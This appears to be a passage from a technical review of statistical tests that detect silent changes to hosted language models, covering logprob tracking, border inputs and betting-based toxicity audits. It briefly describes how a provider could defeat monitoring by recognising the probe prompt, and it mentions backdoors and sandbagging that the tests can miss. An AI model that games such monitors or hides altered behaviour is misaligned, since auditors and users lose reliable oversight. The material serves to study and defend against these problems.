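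Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat each log probability as a random draw and test whether two samples come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis includes the numerical noise, so S has to exceed what the noise alone would produce. Averaging over repeated requests helps because the noise has little systematic direction and tends to cancel, while the effect of a real change does not. Khatri found that changing the batch size moved a model's activations by about the same distance whichever two sizes were compared, as independent rounding errors would.

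When serving is noisier, larger changes go undetected. When Karvonen and colleagues treated two types of graphics card as equally acceptable, the range of normal results widened, which made a small rise in sampling temperature hard to detect for one of their two models.

Software can remove most of this noise by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size. If the hardware also stays the same, a tester could then rerun a request once and check whether the outputs match exactly. The popular serving program vLLM offers this option, but according to its *Batch Invariance* documentation page, the feature is still in beta, is off by default, and may slow the server down.

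### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure how small a change a test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model in four ways:

- full fine-tuning, for between 1 and 512 steps on one conversation each
- LoRA fine-tuning, over the same range
- deleting weights, from about 0.1% of them to all of them
- adding random noise to every weight

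The conversations come from real users talking to GPT-4. Most production models already write much like GPT-4, so training on these conversations should be hard to detect.

Applying TinyChange to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters gave 290 variants. Each batch mixed test prompts with random user requests to imitate a busy server. The evaluation consisted of 1,000 tests comparing each original model with itself and 1,000 comparing each variant with its original, using ten outputs per prompt from each side.

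The results are reported as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with a changed model gives a larger statistic than one with an unchanged model. A test no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The evaluation compared logprob tracking with Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing, which uses a Hamming kernel, and with an accuracy benchmark of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra.

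| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test (input + output) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 + 20 | $0.14 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 + 20,000 | $146 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 + 9,900 | $332 |

Logprob tracking clearly outperforms Model Equality Testing. Its advantage over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but it costs over 2,000 times less than they do. These costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt per hour. A test needs ten new outputs for each prompt, so a tester spending $0.14 a year would wait ten hours for a full sample.

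The overall AUC combines results for drastic and tiny changes, and the methods differ most on the tiny ones. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with only about 0.1% of the weights missing, compared with 6% for the algebra questions and 50% for Model Equality Testing. Logprob tracking also reliably detected a single step of full fine-tuning. Replacing the one-letter prompt with a 33-token prompt improved the AUC by only about 0.01. This small effect makes sense because full fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for every prompt.

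LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to how little it changes the weights. In the smallest Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as a single full step. They argue that LoRA's thin matrices can capture only part of the update that full fine-tuning would make. But they also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for both, and developers usually train LoRA with a much higher one, so a customer's LoRA fine-tune would probably be easier to detect than those in the benchmark.

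### Monitoring 189 live endpoints

A test with a good AUC can still be unusable as an alarm. At a 5% false alarm rate, an hourly test would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. Noise in live outputs can also drift with traffic, which violates the permutation test's assumption that the sample labels are interchangeable.

For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore replaced the p-value with a stricter rule. They sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. For each endpoint, they computed S between consecutive windows of 24 responses and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means a typical candidate token has become about 2.7 times more or less probable. This rule would probably miss the single fine-tuning step that the method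 can detect in controlled experiments.

Even so, they flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks' endpoints had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect to know exactly what the endpoint is running.

No one outside the companies knows how many of the 37 alarms reflected real changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm seems to reflect only a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens. On a small Llama-based model served by Chutes, the names of the returned tokens changed while the probabilities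 stayed the same.

A provider could also defeat the method by recognising the prompt "x" and answering it from the old model. Ordinary policies can interfere with the method too. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made each request more expensive.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely first token. At a temperature near zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time. On a border input, it sometimes gives one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

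The theory starts from logits, the raw scores that a model gives to the candidate tokens. At temperature τ, the probability of a token with logit z is proportional to exp(z/τ), so lowering the temperature exaggerates the differences between logits. Now move the weights a small distance ε in a direction h. Chauvin and colleagues show that the difficulty of detecting this change depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

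SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀ Jᵀ Σ J h

J contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight, so Jh gives the rate at which each logit changes as the weights move along h. The matrix Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance of a one-hot token vector sampled with probabilities p. Everything after 1/τ² is the variance of the rates in Jh, weighting each token by its probability. If all the logits change at the same rate, this variance is zero and the output probabilities don't change.

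For a tester who knows the reference distribution and takes n replies, the best possible test at the 5% level misses the change with a probability of about

P( Z ≤ 1.645 − ε√n · SNR )

where Z is a standard normal variable. Doubling the SNR therefore cuts the number of replies needed to a quarter.

With only two tokens, the formula reduces to SNR² = p(1 − p)d²/τ², where p is the first token's probability and d is the rate at which the gap between the logits widens. The table uses d = 1 and compares a prompt on which the two logits are equal with one on which the first token's logit is 0.1 higher. It also gives the first token's probability before and after a change that widens the gap by 0.01.

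| Temperature | SNR², tied | Probability, tied | SNR², lead of 0.1 | Probability, lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% → 50.2% | 0.25 | 52.5% → 52.7% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 50% → 52.5% | 19.7 | 73.1% → 75.0% |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 50% → 73.1% | 0.45 | 99.995% → 99.998% |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 50% → 99.995% | 4 × 10⁻³⁸ | 100% → 100% |

At temperature 1, the tie makes almost no difference. At 0.001, a handful of replies would be enough to detect the change on the tied prompt, but no realistic number would be enough on the untied one. As the temperature τ falls, 1/τ² grows without limit, and a tie keeps p(1 − p) at a quarter, so the SNR goes to infinity. If there is no tie, the SNR goes to zero, because the second token's probability shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/τ² grows. Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any number of tokens, provided only that the change does not move all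 the tied logits equally. Almost every direction h meets this condition.

Rounding makes exact ties between logits common, though they should never happen if logits can take any value. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 represents numbers in steps of 1/8, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20. When two logits are nearly tied, batch noise can put either one ahead. The noise that limits logprob tracking therefore helps to create border inputs. It also keeps their sensitivity finite in practice, since a change has to move the gap between the logits by an amount comparable to the noise before the replies look different.

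### Finding and using border inputs

A tester can find border inputs, prompts that produce more than one answer at temperature 0, without any knowledge of the model. The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 prompts on each of nine open-weight models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model. They then collected 50 replies to each selected prompt as a reference. To check for a change later, they sent five border inputs three times each.

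The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever a token appears in only one of the two samples. This rule is unreliable with so few replies, because three draws from an unbroken two-way tie give the same token three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. The experiments instead used the distance between the token frequencies and the reference, averaged over the five prompts.

On an extended version of TinyChange, border inputs had an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing reached only 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, even after being adapted to temperature 0 to make it more competitive. For a single step of full fine-tuning, border inputs still had an AUC of 0.87. The $2.20 covers 15 replies every hour, so it isn't comparable with the $0.14 for logprob tracking, which covers one. At ten replies an hour, logprob tracking would cost about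 $1.40 a year.

Most commercial endpoints also have border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one on 73% of 131 endpoints using 1,000 prompts, and on 78% with a longer search that included reasoning models. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified 8 lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, which has twice as many parameters. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year, because most of these endpoints are cheaper than GPT-4.1.

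Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that the tester may have to search for new ties after a change, because the old ones may be gone. Their own monitoring system avoids this by using the same prompts for every model, but it needs 800 requests each time.

### What an alarm means for safety

Both methods use probes chosen for convenience or for sensitivity to any change in the weights. The first token of a reply to "x" has no particular connection with refusals, toxicity or deception. Chauvin and colleagues graded the TinyChange variants by the size of the alteration and did not measure whether any had become more harmful. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the safety evaluations, but it doesn't predict their results. A larger S doesn't mean a worse model either, as the tokenizer change at Chutes illustrates.

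A flagged endpoint's weights may not have changed. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Using a related test, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that changing an endpoint's configuration can cause a rejection even when the model is the same. They add that the test alone cannot identify the cause.

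An alarm is less useful when the endpoint often changes for innocent reasons. *KBF* (2026), which audits companies that resell access to other companies' models, rejects both of Chauvin and colleagues' methods for that purpose because the resellers' systems change so often. One endpoint that Leshin and colleagues monitored set off an alarm at nearly every check, so a safety team would learn almost nothing from those alarms.

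The methods are most useful for a certified model that is supposed to stay fixed. Leshin and colleagues point out that after a silent change, earlier safety tests may no longer apply. At the average rate of 0.86 suspected changes per year, a regulator would have to repeat the full evaluation about once a year for each endpoint, and could use these methods to decide when.

The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because the provider may have recognised the probe or trained with LoRA, which is harder to detect but can still damage safety, as Guo and colleagues found.

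Like the Hamming test, though, these tests can detect training that the tester did not anticipate. A plain safety benchmark barely showed the change to Qi and colleagues' "magic words" model, but a probe such as "x" might well have revealed it. After an unexplained alarm, a good result on the old evaluation is not enough to clear the model, and the regulator should also require the company to disclose what it changed.

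## Auditing toxicity scores with a tolerated difference

A safety team that gets an alarm from a one-letter prompt still has to find out whether the model behaves any worse. Richter and colleagues test behaviour directly by comparing scores, such as toxicity, for the two models' replies. The tester can choose how large a difference to tolerate, and can check for an alarm after every batch of replies instead of fixing the sample size in advance.

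### Scores, tolerance and distance

A behaviour function B takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the toxicity audits, B is Perspective API, a free online classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Each prompt goes to both models. Let b be the score of the reference model's reply and b′ the score of the new checkpoint's reply. Over many random prompts, b has some distribution P and b′ some distribution Q. The null hypothesis is

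D(P, Q) ≤ ε

where D is a distance between distributions and ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0 this is the usual claim that P = Q. Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2023), in *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*, had already built a test for that case, which Richter and colleagues extended to larger tolerances.

Their distance resembles the maximum mean discrepancy, since it too is the largest disagreement between two averages within a family of functions. The family Φ contains functions φ that a small neural network can compute from a score, and the "neural net distance" is

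D(P, Q) = max over φ in Φ of ( E[φ(b)] − E[φ(b′)] ).

Every φ in the family must stay between −q and q for some q below 1/2, which keeps 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) above zero. The family must also contain cφ for every c between −1 and 1. Because c can be −1, swapping the two models leaves the distance unchanged.

A distance of this kind can detect changes that don't show up in the average. Richter and colleagues compare a normal and a Poisson distribution, both with mean 1 and variance 1. If scores below zero counted as unsafe, about 16% of the normal distribution would be unsafe, but none of the Poisson distribution would be.

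### Betting against the null hypothesis

The test belongs to a family of methods that Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) survey in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. These methods measure evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the null hypothesis is false. One audit runs as follows:

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. The tester sends a new prompt to both models and scores the replies, which gives b and b′.
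3. The tester computes the betting score, S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), using a function φ that the network learned from earlier rounds only.
4. The tester multiplies the wealth by S.
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the significance level, the tester stops and rejects the null hypothesis. At the 5% level the threshold is 20.
6. Otherwise the network trains on all the scores so far, to make the average of log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) as large as possible, and the tester returns to step 2.

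In the experiments each round used a batch of prompts, usually 100, and multiplied their betting scores together.

Here are four rounds with invented scores. To keep the arithmetic simple, φ stays fixed at φ(s) = 0.4 − 0.8s, so the gambler wins when the new checkpoint's reply is more toxic than the old one's. The tolerance is 0.02, and exp(0.02) is 1.0202.

| Round | b | b′ | Betting score | Wealth |
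|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.40 / 1.0202 = 1.372 | 1.372 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.92 / 1.0202 = 0.902 | 1.237 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 / 1.0202 = 0.980 | 1.213 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.60 / 1.0202 = 1.568 | 1.902 |

In the third round the scores are equal, but the gambler still loses 2% because of the division by exp(ε). This division reduces the wealth on every pair of replies, so the gambler makes money only if the difference between the models more than offsets the reduction. If these four rounds kept repeating, the wealth would pass 20 in the twentieth round.

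### Why looking after every batch is safe

Suppose the null hypothesis is true. The network settled on φ before the new scores arrived, so the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) can't exceed the distance D, which is at most ε. The expected betting score for one pair of replies is therefore

E[S] ≤ (1 + D) / exp(ε) ≤ (1 + ε) / exp(ε) ≤ 1.

The last step holds because exp(ε) is at least 1 + ε. For ε = 0.02, the bound is 1.02/1.0202, or 0.9998. If each round multiplies the wealth by a factor that averages at most 1, the expected wealth never rises above its starting value.

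Suppose the gambler leaves the table as soon as the wealth reaches 20. No rule for when to leave can turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one, so the expected wealth on leaving is still at most 1. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were 6%, the expected wealth would be at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any chance above 1/20. This result, Ville's inequality, holds over the whole run, however often the tester looks.

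It also lets a tester interpret an unfinished test. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains that a tester may treat 1 divided by the highest wealth so far as a p-value and then continue testing. After the four rounds above, this p-value is 1/1.902, or 0.53. The article adds that this does not permit the tester to change the design of the later rounds.

Repeating an ordinary test as the sample grows raises its false-rejection rate, because each repeat is another chance to reject. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) measured this effect with a method for certifying that an update's unintended effects stay below a declared tolerance. In simulations where the true rate was exactly the 2% tolerance, recomputing a standard fixed-sample bound after every five samples produced a false certificate 33% of the time, compared with a nominal error rate of 5%. A sequential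 test kept the rate to 3.3%.

Richter and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real toxicity scores, repeating a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (a standard two-sample test) after every batch of 25. In 24 runs for each of three unchanged models, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised four false alarms and the betting test raised one. These counts are too small to be strong evidence on their own.

### A blind spot just above the tolerance

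Richter and colleagues also argue that the wealth will eventually grow whenever the distance exceeds ε. This is true for ε = 0 but not for larger tolerances. Wealth multiplies from round to round, so its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the betting score, and log(1 + x) is less than x unless x is zero. Growth therefore requires a function φ for which the average of log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) is above ε, which is stricter than D > ε. With no tolerance, the gambler can make the bets small enough that log(1 + x) is almost equal to x. With a tolerance, the average logarithm must still exceed ε, however small the bets are.

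The loss of power can be large. Suppose a yes-or-no scorer flags 10% of the reference model's replies and 20% of the new checkpoint's, independently of each other, and let q be 0.45. The distance is 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09, but the best φ gives an average logarithm of only 0.0197. With a tolerance of 0.03, the wealth would shrink by about 1% per prompt in the long run, even though the true distance is three times the tolerance. The false alarm guarantee still holds, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the difference is within the tolerance.

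### Detecting the loss of safety training

In their first experiments, Richter and colleagues set ε to zero and deliberately damaged three models: Llama-3 8B Instruct, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on 50,000 BeaverTails instructions paired with unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints during training. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, 200 times the rate Chauvin and colleagues used in TinyChange, so these changes are far larger than a single small training step. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for a model to continue.

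They tested every checkpoint 48 times at the 5% level, with up to 2,000 prompts per test. The test detected even the Llama-3 checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. The more a checkpoint differed from the original, the fewer prompts the test needed, and a few hundred were often enough. Toxicity generally rose during training, though not for Mistral. Gemma was the least toxic of the three models at the start and the most toxic at the end.

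To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, in 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. Of the ten damaged Llama-3 checkpoints, tested the same way, nine gave no false alarms and one gave false alarms in two of 24 runs (8%). A test with a true false alarm rate of 5% would produce none in 24 runs about 29% of the time, so the proof is better evidence of the guarantee than the simulations are.

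### Llama-3 after training on ordinary tasks

The next experiment is closer to what an auditor would face. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on five clusters of tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language-task instructions. Each cluster combined three randomly chosen categories, such as mathematics, translation or turning data into text. The fine-tuning was not intended to make the models toxic, but average toxicity rose in all five models.

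The comparison included a version of Llama-3 trained on an "uncensored" dataset to make it refuse less. The most toxic model, however, was the one trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, which was also furthest from the original by the neural net distance. This is less surprising given that the uncensored model had only 200 training steps, against 2,048 for the others, and that a dataset for detecting stereotypes probably contains offensive text. Even so, an auditor who ranked these models by the purpose of their training data would have wrongly expected the uncensored model to be the most toxic.

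The experiment then varied the tolerance from 0.0038 to 0.076, with 24 tests of 4,000 prompts at each setting. At the smallest tolerances, the test detected a difference above the tolerance for all five models in every run. It did so less often as the tolerance approached each model's estimated distance, and never at the largest tolerances. For one model, the test detected a difference in 3 of 24 runs at each of two settings where the estimated distance was within the tolerance. This may be chance, since a test with a true false alarm rate of 5% would produce three or more false alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time. The estimate of that model's distance could also be wrong.

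The same five models can therefore all pass or all fail, depending on ε. An audit result means little unless the reader knows why the auditor chose that ε.

### An alarm for better translation

Richter and colleagues also applied the test to a second hypothetical case, in which a developer wants to know whether a model's translation ability has changed. They scored behaviour with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. They compared Llama-3 8B with Aya-23-8B, a model built for multilingual use, on translation tasks involving English, French and Spanish.

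Llama-3 had an average BLEU score of 0.168 and Aya 0.297. The test rejected in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. That was the expected result, and it was an alarm about an improvement. (Part of the improvement may not be in translation at all, because Llama-3 sometimes misread the instructions or added chatty English text, which lowers BLEU.)

The test doesn't show whether toxicity rose or fell, because its distance is symmetric. In the four invented rounds, the gambler's wealth grew from a rise in toxicity. If the two columns of scores were swapped, the network would learn the same function turned upside down, and the wealth would grow just as fast from a fall.

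This helps a regulator who expects no change, since a sudden fall in toxicity could mean that the model now refuses everything. But a company that has just trained its model to be less toxic would get an alarm because the training worked. It would then have to compare the average scores to learn whether toxicity rose or fell, and the test gives no guarantee about that comparison.

### Where the tolerances came from

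Richter and colleagues set each tolerance by measuring the distance between Llama-3 and some variant of it:

| Variant that set the tolerance | ε | Model under audit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, changed sampling settings | 0.0038 | Five task-tuned versions | All detected |
| Llama-3 8B, trained to refuse less | 0.076 | Five task-tuned versions | Few or none detected |
| Llama-3 8B, examples in the prompt | 0.0072 | Aya-23-8B | Detected in nearly all runs |
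| Llama-3 70B, examples in the prompt | 0.0604 | Aya-23-35B | Not detected in ten runs |

None of these tolerances measures harm. The changed sampling settings raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, narrowed the choice of tokens at each step, and allowed replies of 250 tokens instead of 100. The resulting distance shows how much a user can shift the scores by adjusting the settings. It is a sensible minimum for triggering an alarm, but a change of that size isn't necessarily safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends assessing safety at every setting available to the user because behaviour may differ between them.

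The less-refusing model is an odd choice for setting the upper limit, because a tolerance of 0.076 allows a shift in toxicity scores as large as the one caused by deliberately weakening a model's refusals. The distance doesn't measure the direction of a shift, so the tolerance also allows an equally large shift towards politeness.

The translation audit with larger models shows how a generous tolerance can hide a real difference. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama-3 70B's BLEU score from 0.079 to 0.121, and Aya-23-35B scored 0.123 without them. The change caused by the examples had set the tolerance, so the test didn't reject when Aya replaced Llama-3 without examples. Because the distance is symmetric, the test probably also wouldn't have rejected if a company had replaced Aya with Llama-3 and lost 35% of its BLEU score. The runs stopped at 600 prompts, so a lack of data may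 have contributed.

An auditor also can't carry a tolerance of 0.0038 over to another set-up, because the estimated distance depends on the network and the amount of data. The true distance is a maximum over all the functions in the family, and the experiments could only estimate it with a network trained on a limited sample. For two damaged Llama-3 checkpoints, the estimate was still rising when the network had used the whole of RealToxicityPrompts. Choosing the tolerance from variants known to be harmless is more systematic, but it also requires judging what counts as harmless.

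Tolerated differences can also add up over time. If a company compares each checkpoint only with the one before, ten updates that each stay within ε could together move the model by as much as 10ε. Comparing every checkpoint with the original certified model avoids this.

### Testing only for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a sequential test that ignores improvements. They had a different problem in mind, in which the model stays fixed and the incoming data changes, but the method needs only a bounded score for which higher is worse. Applied to toxicity, with R for the reference model's average score and R′ for the new checkpoint's, the null hypothesis would be

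R′ ≤ R + ε.

The tester calculates an upper confidence bound on R from a fixed sample. After every new reply, they recalculate a lower bound on R′, using a method whose bounds hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. They raise an alarm when the lower bound on R′ exceeds the upper bound on R by more than ε. Any fall in toxicity, and any rise smaller than ε, counts as benign. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests only for an excessive rise in risk.

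A one-sided tolerance is much easier to discuss than a neural net distance. A regulator and a company that trust the scorer can argue about a limit such as "average toxicity may rise by no more than 0.02."

The betting test can become one-sided too. The proof that the wealth can't be expected to grow requires only that the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most ε. If the tester keeps φ(s) = 0.4 − 0.8s throughout, as in the invented rounds, that average is 0.8 times the rise in mean toxicity. With ε = 0.02, the null hypothesis is then that mean toxicity has risen by no more than 0.025, and a less toxic checkpoint makes the wealth shrink. However, the test then no longer responds to changes in the shape of the distribution that leave the mean unchanged. A tester who worries about rare, extremely toxic replies could instead score each reply 1 if its toxicity exceeds some high threshold and 0 otherwise.

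### Later tests that can also clear an update

When the test of Richter and colleagues does not reject its null hypothesis, the tester learns little. The model may be unchanged, the sample may be too small, or the difference may exceed the tolerance but fall in a range the test cannot detect. A developer deciding whether to release an update would prefer positive evidence that it is no worse. Several tests from 2026 can provide this by rejecting the null hypothesis that the update is worse by at least the tolerance.

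*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a method with two possible verdicts, "regression" and "safe within the tolerance". Two models can differ in accuracy only on inputs where their answers differ, so if they disagree on fewer than 1% of inputs, the new model's accuracy can't have fallen by more than 1 percentage point, and nobody needs to check any answers. When disagreement is more common, people label only a sample of the disagreements. Across 785 pairs of models, 56% of the harmless updates passed without any labels. The median for those that needed labels was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling inputs at random.

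Balachandran's results also show why disagreement alone is a poor measure of harm. Storing weights at 8-bit or 4-bit precision left accuracy almost unchanged, but halving the rank of the final layer's weight matrix, another compression method, lowered it by a median of 14 percentage points. The guarantee does not extend to open-ended text graded by a judge. Two free-text replies to the same prompt nearly always differ in wording, so there would be few agreements to exploit.

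*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) classifies an update as an improvement, a deterioration or negligible. Each prompt has an outcome Z of 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. If θ is the average outcome and δ the tolerance, the update is an improvement when θ > δ, a deterioration when θ < −δ, and negligible in between. Four one-sided betting tests run on the same data, and each rejects its null hypothesis when its wealth reaches 2/α, or 40 at the 5% level. Whatever the true θ, a wrong verdict requires rejecting one of two true null hypotheses, so its probability is at most α.

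In its simplest form, each test multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(Z − δ), where λ is the size of the bet. Because λ also multiplies the tolerance δ, a smaller bet subtracts less for the tolerance. This removes the blind spot, since the wealth can grow whenever θ exceeds δ, even slightly.

Zhou and colleagues have people label the outcomes and use a judge model to choose which prompts they label. An inaccurate judge slows the process but does not invalidate the verdict. They tested the method on correct and incorrect answers, but the same three outcomes would also fit harmful and harmless replies. A toxicity audit would then use a limited number of human judgements instead of depending entirely on an automatic scorer.

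### Dependence on the scorer

This dependence is a practical problem for the toxicity audits. Richter and colleagues interpret a Perspective score as the percentage of readers who would find a text toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that interpretation in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that the scores do not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators. A rise of 0.02 in the average score therefore does not correspond to a fixed number of people harmed or offended.

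The scorer has also changed without notice. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. An auditor who compared a reference model's stored scores with a new checkpoint's later scores could therefore reject the null hypothesis because the scorer had changed. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) recommends always rescoring the old text. Richter and colleagues' procedure avoids the problem if the tester scores both models' replies in the same round.

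Hartmann and colleagues also cite evidence that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If that limit applied here, roughly half of each full-length 250-token reply would have gone unscored, and the smallest tolerance was based partly on those replies. Auditors can check this only until December 31, 2026, when Jigsaw will close the service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Later audits will need another scorer and new tolerances.

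The test is robust to some kinds of scoring error. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rate. A scorer that consistently rates replies too high or too low also does no harm, provided the network can learn to undo the distortion. An error that affects only one model's replies is more serious. If a new checkpoint starts using slang that the scorer wrongly rates as abusive, the test will correctly detect a change in the scores, which the auditor may mistake for a change in behaviour.

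Some behaviours have no adequate scorer. Richter and colleagues say that behaviours such as deception, hallucination and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) may be hard to judge from a prompt and a reply alone. They also warn that the test can miss highly isolated changes such as backdoors, including Qi and colleagues' "magic words". Even if a random prompt contained the words, a single pair of replies could not double the gambler's wealth, however toxic the new reply was, because each φ lies between −1/2 and 1/2.

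## How much of a detected difference matters

A toxicity audit can miss a harmful change in any property other than toxicity. Two groups have instead measured the whole difference between two sets of replies and then asked how much of it matters. Acharyya and colleagues compare this difference with others that the user regards as harmless. Arnold and Lörch (2025) calculate how much of it concerns a particular aspect of the replies, such as alignment or verbosity.

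### Two ways of writing a name

Acharyya and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct two nearly identical questions and counted the "Yes" answers. About 87.0% of the replies to "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" were "Yes". The rate was 94.8% when they wrote "R.A. Fisher" and asked whether he was "a great man". With 168,700 replies to each question, the p-value was practically zero. About 210 replies per question would be enough to detect this difference 80% of the time, according to the formula for yes-or-no scores.

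To avoid such rejections, they use a composite null hypothesis, which covers many distributions at once. The user lists variants of the original question that ought to make no difference. The null hypothesis is that the "Yes" rate for a new question lies between the lowest and highest rates for those variants. The test has four steps:

1. Draw m variants from the list and send each one r times.
2. Send the new question r times.
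3. Calculate the gap between the new question's "Yes" rate, p̂′, and each variant's rate, p̂ⱼ, and keep the smallest: T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if T is greater than a threshold ε.

The tester needs enough variants for one to have a rate close to that of any harmless question. Suppose the variants' true rates are spread evenly between a and b. The chance that a variant falls within ε of a harmless question's rate is then at least ε/(b − a), so the chance that all m variants miss is at most (1 − ε/(b − a))ᵐ. For rates between 0.4 and 0.6 and a threshold of ε = 0.05, 11 variants bring the chance that all miss below 5%. With ε = 0.01, it takes 59 variants.

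However, adding variants also reduces power, because each one is another chance for a noisy estimate to land near the new question's rate. In an invented example, every variant has a true rate of 90%, the new question has an observed rate of 80%, and ε is 0.05. With 100 replies per variant, the test rejects 93% of the time for one variant but only 22% of the time for 20. Collecting 1,000 replies per variant raises the 22% to almost 100%. Acharyya and colleagues show that their guarantees hold in the limit if r grows faster than m².

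Their own list combined different titles, forms of Fisher's name and job descriptions, such as "Professor", "worked as a" and "biostatistician". The test now rarely detected a difference for the question with "R.A. Fisher". It easily detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", but needed more replies to detect a change to "geneticist", which is closer in meaning.

Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 10% took a budget of two million replies. Generating all the replies for the experiment took about 100 hours on one graphics card and cost about $200, which is affordable only because the model is small and each answer is a single word. Even with a larger budget, the test can be insensitive. In one run with a five-million-reply budget, it used 26 variants, estimated the harmless range as 89.8% to 100%, and set ε at 0.085. If the variants' rates were spread evenly over that range,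 the test would almost never reject a question with a true rate of 85%, because rejection would require all 26 variants to have rates above 93.5%.

The method covers only yes-or-no answers so far. Acharyya and colleagues asked another model to describe why Fisher was great and ran a standard test of equality on the free-text replies. The test still rejected equality too often when only the full stops differed. They leave a composite null for free text to future work.

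### Harmless fine-tunes as the standard of comparison

The same idea suggests a test for checkpoints, though this is an inference from the method of Acharyya and colleagues, who did not try it. They hold the model fixed and vary the question, but a tester could hold the prompts fixed and vary the model, using benign fine-tunes of the reference model in place of the harmless questions. The tester would measure the distance from the new checkpoint to each benign fine-tune and raise an alarm only if the smallest distance exceeded a threshold. A change of tone that ordinary fine-tuning often causes would then no longer trigger an alarm. Drug-safety researchers have used a similar technique to calibrate p-values.

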